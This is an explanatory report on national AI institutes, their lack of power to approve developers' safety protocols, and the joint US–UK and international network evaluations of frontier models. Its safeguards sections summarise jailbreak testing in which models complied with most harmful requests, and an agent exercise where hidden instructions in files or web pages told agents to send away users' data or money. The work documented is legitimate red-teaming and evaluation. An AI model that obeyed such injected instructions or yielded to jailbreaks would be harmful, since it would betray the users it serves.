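# Cross-border review and mutual recognition among national AI institutes

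## What would it mean for a national AI institute to approve a developer's safety protocol?

A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in 2023. Ten countries besides the United Kingdom now have one, including France and Japan, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, as a committee of British MPs noted in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), and British law does not easily reach those firms. An institute in any other country therefore spends much of its time on foreign models.

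As far as public documents show, no national AI institute today approves a foreign developer's safety protocol, and no second country accepts such an approval instead of repeating the work. Whether they could depends on what "approve" and "accept" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### The institutes and their names

The British institute grew out of a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. The government set up the taskforce in April 2023, according to Kore and Dhawan in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, obtained promises from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that it could examine their models before release. By November 2023 the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. That month the US government announced its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside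 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Both governments wanted their own staff to be able to check the companies' claims about their models.

Both bodies changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had already put chemical, biological and cyber misuse at the top of its testing priorities before the renaming, though it also studied wider effects on society, so Kore and Dhawan may overstate the change when they call it a fundamental pivot. In July 2026 the government moved the institute into the Cabinet Office,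 the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the new body's main role as "more or less the same", as it would still evaluate models and serve as the industry's point of contact in government. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick as also giving CAISI the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That makes it an awkward partner for any foreign authority that wants to set conditions for an American developer.

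In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence", and by October the US body, CAISI, had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most writing about it, including assessments on its own web page, uses the older name.

### What a safety protocol contains

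A safety protocol, or frontier safety framework, is a set of rules that a developer writes for measuring severe risks from its models and for responding when those risks reach set levels. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It defines two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical.

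In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if, without human help, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find and exploit useful software flaws. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems with no human involved. OpenAI looks for these abilities first with automated tests, which are quick to repeat, and then, when needed, with slower work by experts.

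At the High threshold, OpenAI may not release the model until it has safeguards it judges sufficient. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, and its rule is to halt further development until it has specified what those would be. An internal committee reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

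So the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can amend the document. Other developers work in much the same way. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises evidence to the British MPs showing that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

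The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes work on "capability thresholds", which are measurable abilities that indicate a severe risk and should trigger set actions. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU accepted that governments had a significant role in such thresholds. Yet in November 2026 the MPs still put the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first in their list of ten gaps in British safeguards. A British official reviewing a protocol could check that it was complete and that the company had followed it, but would have no public standard for deciding whether its thresholds were in the right place.

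### Enforced self-regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe an arrangement called "enforced self-regulation". The state requires each firm to write rules fitted to its own business, and a public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The firm's own compliance staff do most of the daily inspection, and they must tell the agency if managers overrule them. Once the agency has approved the rules, breaking them is an offence, as if the legislature had written them.

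This approach is attractive for a fast-moving technology because the people who know the product draft the rules and can revise them faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that an agency would have to read and understand a separate rulebook for every firm, that firms would draft in their own favour, and that compliance staff who depend on the firm for their pay might keep quiet. With only a handful of frontier developers, there are fewer rulebooks to review than there would be in, say, food production. Self-serving drafting is probably a worse problem in AI, because the firm knows so much more about its models than the agency does.

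Developers' safety protocols are the privately written rules that form the first step of this scheme. Neither Britain nor the US federal government provides the public approval or the legal penalty.

### Testing, reviewing, approving and enforcing

Testing a model means measuring what it can do, or how well its safeguards hold, for example by giving it hacking exercises. Both institutes do this, and they tested models together in 2024. UK AISI gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements. It has no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on the companies' goodwill. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October 2026 that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

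CAISI's testing is voluntary too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its task as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Classified work is handled separately. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The White House finished the framework for this in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. CAISI has some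 role in the framework, but outsiders cannot tell how large that role is.

A reviewer of a safety protocol studies the company's rules instead of its model. The reviewer checks whether the thresholds are clear, whether the tests would detect a model crossing one, and whether the safeguards would hold. The review ends in advice, which the company may ignore. UK AISI comes close to this when it checks a company's safety claims and reports weaknesses in its safeguards. NIST's list of tasks for CAISI includes guidelines and voluntary standards, which a developer could build into its protocol, but not review of the protocols themselves. A good test result cannot replace such a review. Even if an institute found that a model fell well short of a dangerous level of skill, the finding would not show whether the company has a sound plan for the next model, which may come close to that level or reach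 it.

An institute that approved a safety protocol would be deciding, with legal effect, that the protocol is adequate. Neither the British nor the American institute can do this. UK AISI "is not a regulator", in the words of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Under Section 3(c) of the American order, the testing provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, though Congress could still create such a requirement. Lutnick had put the policy more bluntly in May 2025, saying "we're not going to regulate it", a remark repeated in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

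Approval faces a scientific obstacle as well as a legal one. In *Early lessons*, the British institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Testing has advanced since then, but the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) still described AI verification (checking claims about how developers build and test their systems) as an "emerging field".

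Enforcement means making the company keep to the protocol, by inspecting it, fining it or stopping a release. Neither institute has these powers. An executive order by President Biden required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government, but President Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in 2025. The British MPs want a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. Ministers are so far only considering stronger protections through a cyber security bill. The European Union has wider powers over developers, and it has put its AI safety unit inside the office that implements its AI Act, so that one office handles both technical evaluation and enforcement.

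### What a foreign authority might accept

Suppose one government did approve a protocol. The home jurisdiction is where the developer is based, and a host jurisdiction is any other place where it offers the model. A host authority could accept four things from abroad, each requiring more trust than the one before.

A test method is the least demanding thing for one institute to accept from another. UK AISI wrote Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and published it for anyone to use. A foreign institute that adopts Inspect still runs every test itself and draws its own conclusions.

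To accept somebody else's test result, the host must also trust how they ran the test. A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. They can rewrite the prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on the task or break through its safeguards. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to measure the most a model can do. Its lightest tests take a few days and give low confidence, while its most thorough ones take several weeks. A second authority can do little with a score unless it knows the method and effort behind it. The score can also become outdated, since an update or a new tool can change what the model can do. The international network of institutes has run joint exercises to see how far members' results agree.

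A host might next recognise an assessor's competence. It would agree in advance to accept a particular body's future results, so it has to judge that body's skill, resources and independence. CAISI would be a difficult case at present. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article from November 2026, reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over its findings, while others expect that closeness to the president could bring it standing and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. UK AISI also has over 100 technical staff by its own account, but a foreign authority might reasonably ask how free it is to criticise companies that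 can withdraw its access.

Approval is the most demanding decision because it requires a judgement about how much danger is tolerable, as well as all the technical work. The British MPs hold that such judgements must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. A host country that accepted a foreign approval as final would be letting another country's officials decide how much danger its own public should tolerate, even if it accepted all their measurements.

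Accepting any of these can take three legal forms. *Mutual recognition* is an agreement between two or more jurisdictions to accept each other's specified results or decisions without repeating the work. EU countries treat driving licences this way, so a driver who passed the test in Portugal may drive in Poland without taking another. *Equivalence* is one jurisdiction's own finding that another's rules achieve the same result. A government might find that a neighbour's organic-farming rules are as good as its own and let food with the neighbour's certificate be sold as organic. It can withdraw that finding later, and the neighbour does not have to accept its certificates in return.

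*Reliance* means using a foreign authority's work as evidence while keeping one's own decision. A surgeon does this when she uses a scan from a hospital abroad without repeating it, but decides for herself whether to operate. Reliance is the easiest arrangement for the institutes as they stand because it needs neither a treaty nor a power to approve anything. UK AISI could use a CAISI evaluation in its advice to ministers now, if CAISI were willing to share it and explain how it ran the tests.

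## What did the joint US–UK tests of 2024 examine and find?

In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They published their methods and scores in two technical reports, which show how they divided the work and how far one institute could have relied on the other. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing the two institutes.

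### The agreements behind the tests

Michelle Donelan, then UK Technology Secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, as the UK government (2024) announced. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), which summarises the memorandum, the two countries' institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including common methods and infrastructure. They also planned to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as national laws and contracts allowed. An institute's agreement with a company may therefore limit what it can tell a foreign partner. In the published summary, neither government promises to accept the other's results.

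Within three months, the US institute had received test results from the UK. UK AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic launched it in June 2024, and Anthropic disclosed that US AISI (as CAISI was then called) had received the results. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure a rare move.

Outsiders could not tell how thorough that first test was. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic as saying that UK AISI tested a "near-final model". The post argues that the access was probably as shallow as possible, since Anthropic would otherwise have advertised deeper access. Anthropic had its own techniques for getting answers from a model that would normally refuse, and the post infers that it did not share them. This is an argument from silence, but the concern is reasonable because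 a score depends so much on how hard the testers can try.

On 29 August, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give US AISI access to their major new models before and after public release. US AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with UK AISI. It could now test these companies' models itself instead of depending on what the British sent over, and the two institutes could compare findings on the same model.

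### How the institutes ran the tests

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the institutes' work as "separate but complementary tests". They examined four areas: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards, meaning the defences that make a model refuse harmful requests. Their tests of o1 covered only the first three areas.

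US AISI and UK AISI had what they called a limited period of access to each model, and did not publish its length. According to their technical report on Sonnet, staff first ran a set of practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the set-up that might have limited the model's performance. They then fixed the prompts and the testing software, ran the full set of tests and reviewed the results. With o1, faults remained after the full run, so they made more fixes and ran everything again.

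Many of the tests used the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The testing software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed its next action, such as running a command, and the software carried it out in an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

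For comparison, the institutes ran the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, though they did not run every model on every test. They added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison when they tested o1. In the Sonnet tests, they had tuned their agents to suit the two Anthropic models, so small leads over OpenAI's models mean little. The early version of o1 often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in their o1 report that a version better suited to tool use might score higher.

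These are the main scores that the institutes published for the areas where both reported results on both models:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
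| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking tests, the institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. This is sensible because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it failed. The other rows show average performance on a single attempt.

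The institutes also gave most scores a standard error, which estimates how much an average might have changed with different tasks. It does not capture how a better-designed agent would have scored. The institutes spent much less on each task than paying a human to do it would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve.

### Biology

US AISI published its findings on biology, but UK AISI withheld its own from both reports, so the reports gave other governments evidence on biology from only one country.

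US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. It gave the models 1,166 questions, 600 of them about DNA and protein sequences and the rest about data tables, scientific figures, laboratory protocols and cloning. The LAB-Bench team had also given the questions to experts with PhD-level training, who could use software on the sequence and cloning questions. US AISI therefore let the models use biological software on those questions too.

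With these tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and significantly worse in the other three categories. o1 equalled the experts on tables and appeared weaker elsewhere. With one attempt per question, the experts clearly led o1 on the 33 cloning questions, but o1 matched them when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took its most frequent answer.

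US AISI suspected that models were picking likely answers without working them through, so for the o1 exercise it rewrote 200 sequence questions so that the model had to supply its own answer. Scores generally fell. Some of o1's answers were off by only one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, found the Sonnet results alarming and argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that they revealed significant shortcomings in both biology and safeguards. The biology results only weakly support that view. US AISI tested ordinary research skills and deliberately left out knowledge of biological weapons, and a good score on multiple-choice questions does not show that someone using the model would succeed in a laboratory. US AISI itself recommended studies in which people carry out real laboratory tasks with and without a model's help.

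### Cyber-attacks

Both institutes tested hacking skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from professional competitions. UK AISI used 47, of which 15 were public, and experts wrote the other 32 privately for the institute. Private challenges are less likely to have been in a model's training data, but outsiders cannot inspect them or repeat the test.

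UK AISI also graded its tasks by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with no security training, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in security. US AISI roughly estimated difficulty by how long the fastest human team took in the original competition.

The upgraded Sonnet performed about as well as the best older models. On the American test, it solved 13 challenges, against 14 for the best comparison model. On the 14 British apprentice tasks, it scored 36% against 29%, a lead of only one task.

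UK AISI staff then helped Sonnet with three tasks that it had failed alone, to see how much assistance it needed, which US AISI did not do. On one task, they gave it the right strategy and part of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. This test is closer to how a criminal might use a model, with a person stepping in whenever it gets stuck.

o1 compared better with other models in the US institute's tests than in the UK institute's. On the US challenges, o1 scored 45%, with a standard error of 8 points, while the best comparison model scored 35%. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. On the UK tasks, o1 scored below the upgraded Sonnet at both difficulty levels, although UK AISI judged the two to be within the margin of error on most individual skills.

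In the American tests, o1 was the best of the five models at hacking, while in the British tests Sonnet was level with it or slightly ahead. Both results could be correct, because the tasks differed and the gaps were small. But a host authority that planned to rely on a single foreign test would have needed to know which skills it covered.

It would also have needed to read past the summary. The summary at the start of the cyber chapter in US AISI and UK AISI's o1 report lists o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 46%, level with Sonnet. The detailed results give 36%, as does the institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The 46% figure is probably a mistake.

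### Software and AI development

The institutes tested whether models could write software and improve other AI systems, partly because a model that is harmless itself might help someone build a dangerous one.

US AISI gave each model nine machine-learning problems from MLAgentBench, a public collection. In one, the model had to train a system to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100% meant matching the best human entry. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, with a standard error of 7 points, and the older Sonnet averaged 46% (48% in the institutes' summary). US AISI did not consider the difference statistically significant. o1 scored about the same as the best comparison models.

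UK AISI used its own set of tasks, more than half of which it had adapted from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The tasks ranged from looking things up on the web to repairing faulty servers, and UK AISI estimated that each would take a human expert between five minutes and 20 hours. The upgraded Sonnet was clearly ahead of the comparison models in general reasoning and barely ahead in software engineering.

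o1 did noticeably worse than Sonnet in software engineering, by 50% to 67%. The widest gap came in a group of tasks where some of the tools were deliberately broken and the model had to notice. o1 succeeded in 24% of these and Sonnet in 72%. Since this version of o1 had trouble with tools in general, the result may reflect an unfinished product more than a lack of programming skill.

UK AISI disclosed faults in its Sonnet test. It had attempted some tasks fewer times than it intended, and it may have recorded some technical breakdowns as failures by the model. It believed it had corrected most of these errors. Another authority could hardly have discovered them from the scores alone, so others need this kind of disclosure to use the results.

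### Safeguards

The tests of the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards offer the best direct comparison of the institutes, because both took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. Both chose the same three categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and other illegal activities. Both then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

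They even had one jailbreak in common. UK AISI had developed it for the older Sonnet from a publicly known technique, and US AISI used it too. But they scored the answers differently:

- UK AISI had a language model decide whether each answer complied with the request, yes or no. With the shared jailbreak, Sonnet complied with 78% of the HarmBench requests at the first attempt, and with 98% when UK AISI allowed five attempts.
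- US AISI had a language model rate each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1. With the shared jailbreak, or any of the three others that US AISI reported, at least half scored 4 or 5.

One set of scores cannot be converted into the other. A vague but relevant answer could count as a success on the British scale and score only 2 on the American one. Both institutes checked their automatic markers against human judgement. UK AISI's staff agreed with its automatic marker more than 90% of the time on the shared jailbreak. US AISI's staff marked 50 answers by hand, and its automatic marker gave the same score in 32 cases and came within one point in 47.

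In further tests, UK AISI ran Sonnet as an agent on harmful tasks that required several tools, and found that a simple jailbreak raised compliance from 13% to 84%. To check whether its main jailbreak made the model less capable, it applied the jailbreak to harmless science questions. Accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%, so an attacker using the jailbreak would have lost little capability.

Both institutes concluded that people could routinely get round the safeguards tested. This is the firmest agreement in either report, and it held even though the institutes scored their tests differently. The two findings are not wholly independent, since UK AISI had supplied or adapted two of the four jailbreaks the US institute used, but the other two also worked. Both institutes added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

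US AISI and UK AISI were careful not to say which requests a model should refuse. They noted that companies define acceptable use differently and that some of the relevant responsibilities differ between the US and the UK. Two countries could therefore agree on how easily a safeguard fails and still disagree on what it should block.

The safeguards test also shows that US AISI had more access than ordinary customers by the autumn. The institute marked the answers with an unreleased version of Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet that would not refuse to read and grade harmful material.

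### The same model, tested twice

Because the institutes used the upgraded Sonnet as a comparison model for o1, they published two sets of scores for it within a month, and the scores differed. On the American machine-learning test, the upgraded Sonnet's score fell from 57% to 49% and the older Sonnet's from 46% to 30%. On the British apprentice hacking tasks, the upgraded Sonnet's score rose from 36% to 46%.

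US AISI had changed its machine-learning test in the meantime. It raised the number of attempts at each problem from five to ten and the step limit from 60 to 100. Its detailed results for o1 cover eight of the nine problems. The British set of apprentice tasks had shrunk from 14 to 13. With so few tasks, chance could also have moved the averages by several points.

Most of these shifts are small compared with the stated errors, but as large as many of the gaps the institutes reported between models. If an institute's score for a model can move by eight or ten points between two reports, a foreign authority should not set a pass mark that depends on a difference of that size. It would do better to ask for the exact version of the test and, where it can, run a sample of the tasks itself.

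### What "joint" and "pre-deployment" meant

The two institutes used the same basic agent design, discussed each other's methods and interpretations, and wrote a single joint report on each model. US AISI also ran its hacking and machine-learning tests on UK AISI's Inspect software, a clear case of one institute accepting another's method.

The US and UK institutes did not accept each other's results in place of their own. Where both tested the same area, each ran its own tests in full. Each finding in the reports comes from one institute or the other, and they did not combine their scores or issue a common verdict. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and called the testing parallel. That description is fair except for the safeguards work, where the two institutes shared the attacks themselves.

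The institutes measured the models' abilities and safeguards. They did not review the developers' safety protocols, either to judge whether Anthropic or OpenAI had set its danger thresholds in the right place or to check whether it had followed its own rules. Anthropic ran its own tests of Sonnet under its safety protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presents the institutes' work separately, as part of the company's effort to partner with outside experts.

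Both companies received the initial findings before they released their models and could act on them, but they did not need permission to release. As NIST described them, the August agreements gave US AISI access to models, joint research and the opportunity to give feedback. NIST did not mention a power to delay a release. In both technical reports, the institutes told readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet even though both institutes had found that its safeguards were easy to circumvent.

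The institutes did their "pre-deployment" testing before each model's release but published the results afterward. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the findings followed on 18 December. A third government that relied on these publications would have learned about each model's weaknesses only after its own citizens could use it. To make a decision before release, it would have needed to see the results privately, which the companies' contracts with the institutes might not have allowed.

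The tested model could also differ from the one people eventually used. OpenAI gave the institutes a version of o1 that did not yet have all its planned protections, and the institutes made no claims about any other version. They recommended longer tests and continued monitoring after release, because users with more time would find new ways to improve a model's performance and, in Sonnet's case, to get around its safeguards.

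## What has the international network of institutes agreed, and do its members' tests give the same results?

The British and American institutes also belong to a larger group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members have agreed on many points about how to run a test, but they have not promised to accept one another's results. They have held three joint exercises since 2024. In the first, three institutes ran the same arithmetic test on the same model, and their scores differed by more than six points until they shared their code and found out why.

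### From Seoul to San Diego

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU said they aimed to build a network of institutes. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published, they said they would try to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable, so that one institute could use another's tools and data alongside its own. They also mentioned exchanging tests and sharing information about models "as appropriate", but not recognising one another's results.

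Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members. Kenya took the last initial place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. When the Network launched in San Francisco that November, its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, which chaired it. It still had the same ten members in July 2026.

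In their *Mission Statement* (2024), the members of what was then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described themselves as "technical organisations" and chose four areas of work: research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting tests, and global inclusion and information sharing. None of these commits a member to accept another's test. NIST wrote in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* that the US government hoped the Network would help members "harmonize approaches and minimize duplication of resources", which is also why governments often adopt mutual recognition.

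Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. In a joint statement on risk assessment, they raised the possibility of carrying out assessments together. A foreign authority would probably care most about reproducibility, because it could then check a result by repeating some or all of the test.

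Shortly before the network's launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that the members work towards a consensus on developers' safety protocols. The members have so far put most of their joint effort into testing models instead.

The Network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which presented the change as a stronger focus on the science of measurement. The Network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done.

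NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists CAISI's aims for the Network as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and adds that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests. Other members presumably have national interests in mind too. But most of the leading developers are based in the US, so other members have reason to ask whether CAISI prefers a method because it measures well or because it suits American companies. They can judge this more easily if CAISI publishes its methods in enough detail for them to rerun the tests.

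### The arithmetic test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Anyone can download it, so the institutes did not need a confidential agreement with Meta. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about passages of text, including some questions that the text does not answer. MMMLU tests academic knowledge in 14 languages.

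The Network acknowledged in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* that models had probably come close to the maximum score on the first two by then. This mattered little because the institutes wanted to compare their procedures, not to learn anything new about Llama. Their experts met weekly and wrote down their choices.

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. But Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US.

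To find the reason, the institutes exchanged code and logs and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings:

- **The length limit.** A model that reasons step by step can run out of room before it states its answer if the limit is too low.
- **The parsing.** This is the step in which the testing software picks the final answer out of the model's text. If it picks the wrong number, or finds none, it marks a correct solution as wrong.

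Singapore at first counted about ten wrong answers in every hundred, but about six of these came from the way it had set up the test. After these were corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, which is more than the two institutes' stated margins of error (0.6 and 0.5 points) combined. The Network does not explain this remaining gap. The UK may have used different solved examples, since the Network describes only the American and Singaporean sets as the same.

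A foreign authority that had received only the 89.9% figure would have had little reason to doubt it. The three institutes noticed the fault because they had all run the test, and they could trace it because nothing in the test was secret. Noticing and tracing a fault would be harder with tests related to biological weapons. UK AISI left its biology findings out even of its joint reports with the US.

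On SQuAD2.0, the institutes wrote different instructions on purpose, to see how much it mattered:

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning and no examples | 82.7 |

These are F1 scores, which rise when an answer includes the correct words and fall when it includes others. The US had also spent extra time improving its instructions. Nobody had made a mistake, so debugging could not have closed the gap of more than nine points. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get. A regulator worried about misuse would want the American score, which is closer to what a determined user would get, or a higher one if more effort could produce it.

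Only US AISI ran MMMLU, so those results can't be compared between institutes. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. US AISI gave it examples of step-by-step reasoning in English whatever the test language, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Two larger exercises

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, examined whether a test's results change with its language. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The questions tested the models' safeguards on privacy, crime and intellectual property, and their resistance to jailbreaks. Language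 models graded the answers, and members with experts in the relevant language checked the grades by hand.

The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, apart from outliers in areas such as privacy. But the human reviewers disagreed with those grades in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute that used only the automatic grades might have concluded that the safeguards worked about equally well in most languages.

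The UK led a separate test of Mistral Large's hacking skills. It used Cybench, which US AISI had used to test Sonnet and o1, and a French set of 13,000 prompts. The testers ran every item ten times. Japan and South Korea supplied translations, and the US was among the members that contributed comments and analysis. This time, the members agreed on their prompts at the start and all used the UK's Inspect software. They found that this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their results.

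The Network published its third joint testing exercise in July 2025, when its members met in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The exercise tested AI agents, and nine of the ten members took part. The US did not, though the others used a version of Cybench from CAISI, the US institute.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in full in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Singapore led the first part, which covered fraud and leaks of private information. Two unnamed models were each given 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated so that the agents could do no real harm. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction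 to send away the user's data or money. In a third group, the request was vague or carried a risk the user had not noticed, such as posting a list of messages that included a password.

The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one about 23%. In the second exercise, which tested ordinary conversation, the best pass rates had reached about 99%. Because the models and tasks differed, the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

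For the second part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the hacking skills of two more unnamed models, Model E and Model F. They used Cybench and InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They ran a standard version first and then varied one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Part played by the US |
|---|---|---|
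| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Co-led it and ran all three benchmarks |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore and UK, with some repeats by Australia and Japan | Contributed comments and analysis on hacking |
| Third, July 2025 | Singapore, UK, EU and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea | Did not take part, but had written code that the others used |

After the pilot, the members mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. In the second exercise, Australia reran the safeguard tests in Mandarin and Japan reran them in Japanese, to see whether running the models on different systems changed the results. The Network's February report does not include the scores from these reruns. In the third exercise, the institutes that ran the hacking tests did not publish separate scores. Dividing the work is efficient, and it is a modest form of reliance because most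 members analysed results that others had produced. But it leaves the pilot as almost the only public evidence on whether members get the same score when each runs the same test.

### How one benchmark can give different scores

A tester makes many choices between picking a benchmark and reporting a score. The third exercise gives the best idea of how much each choice can affect that score.

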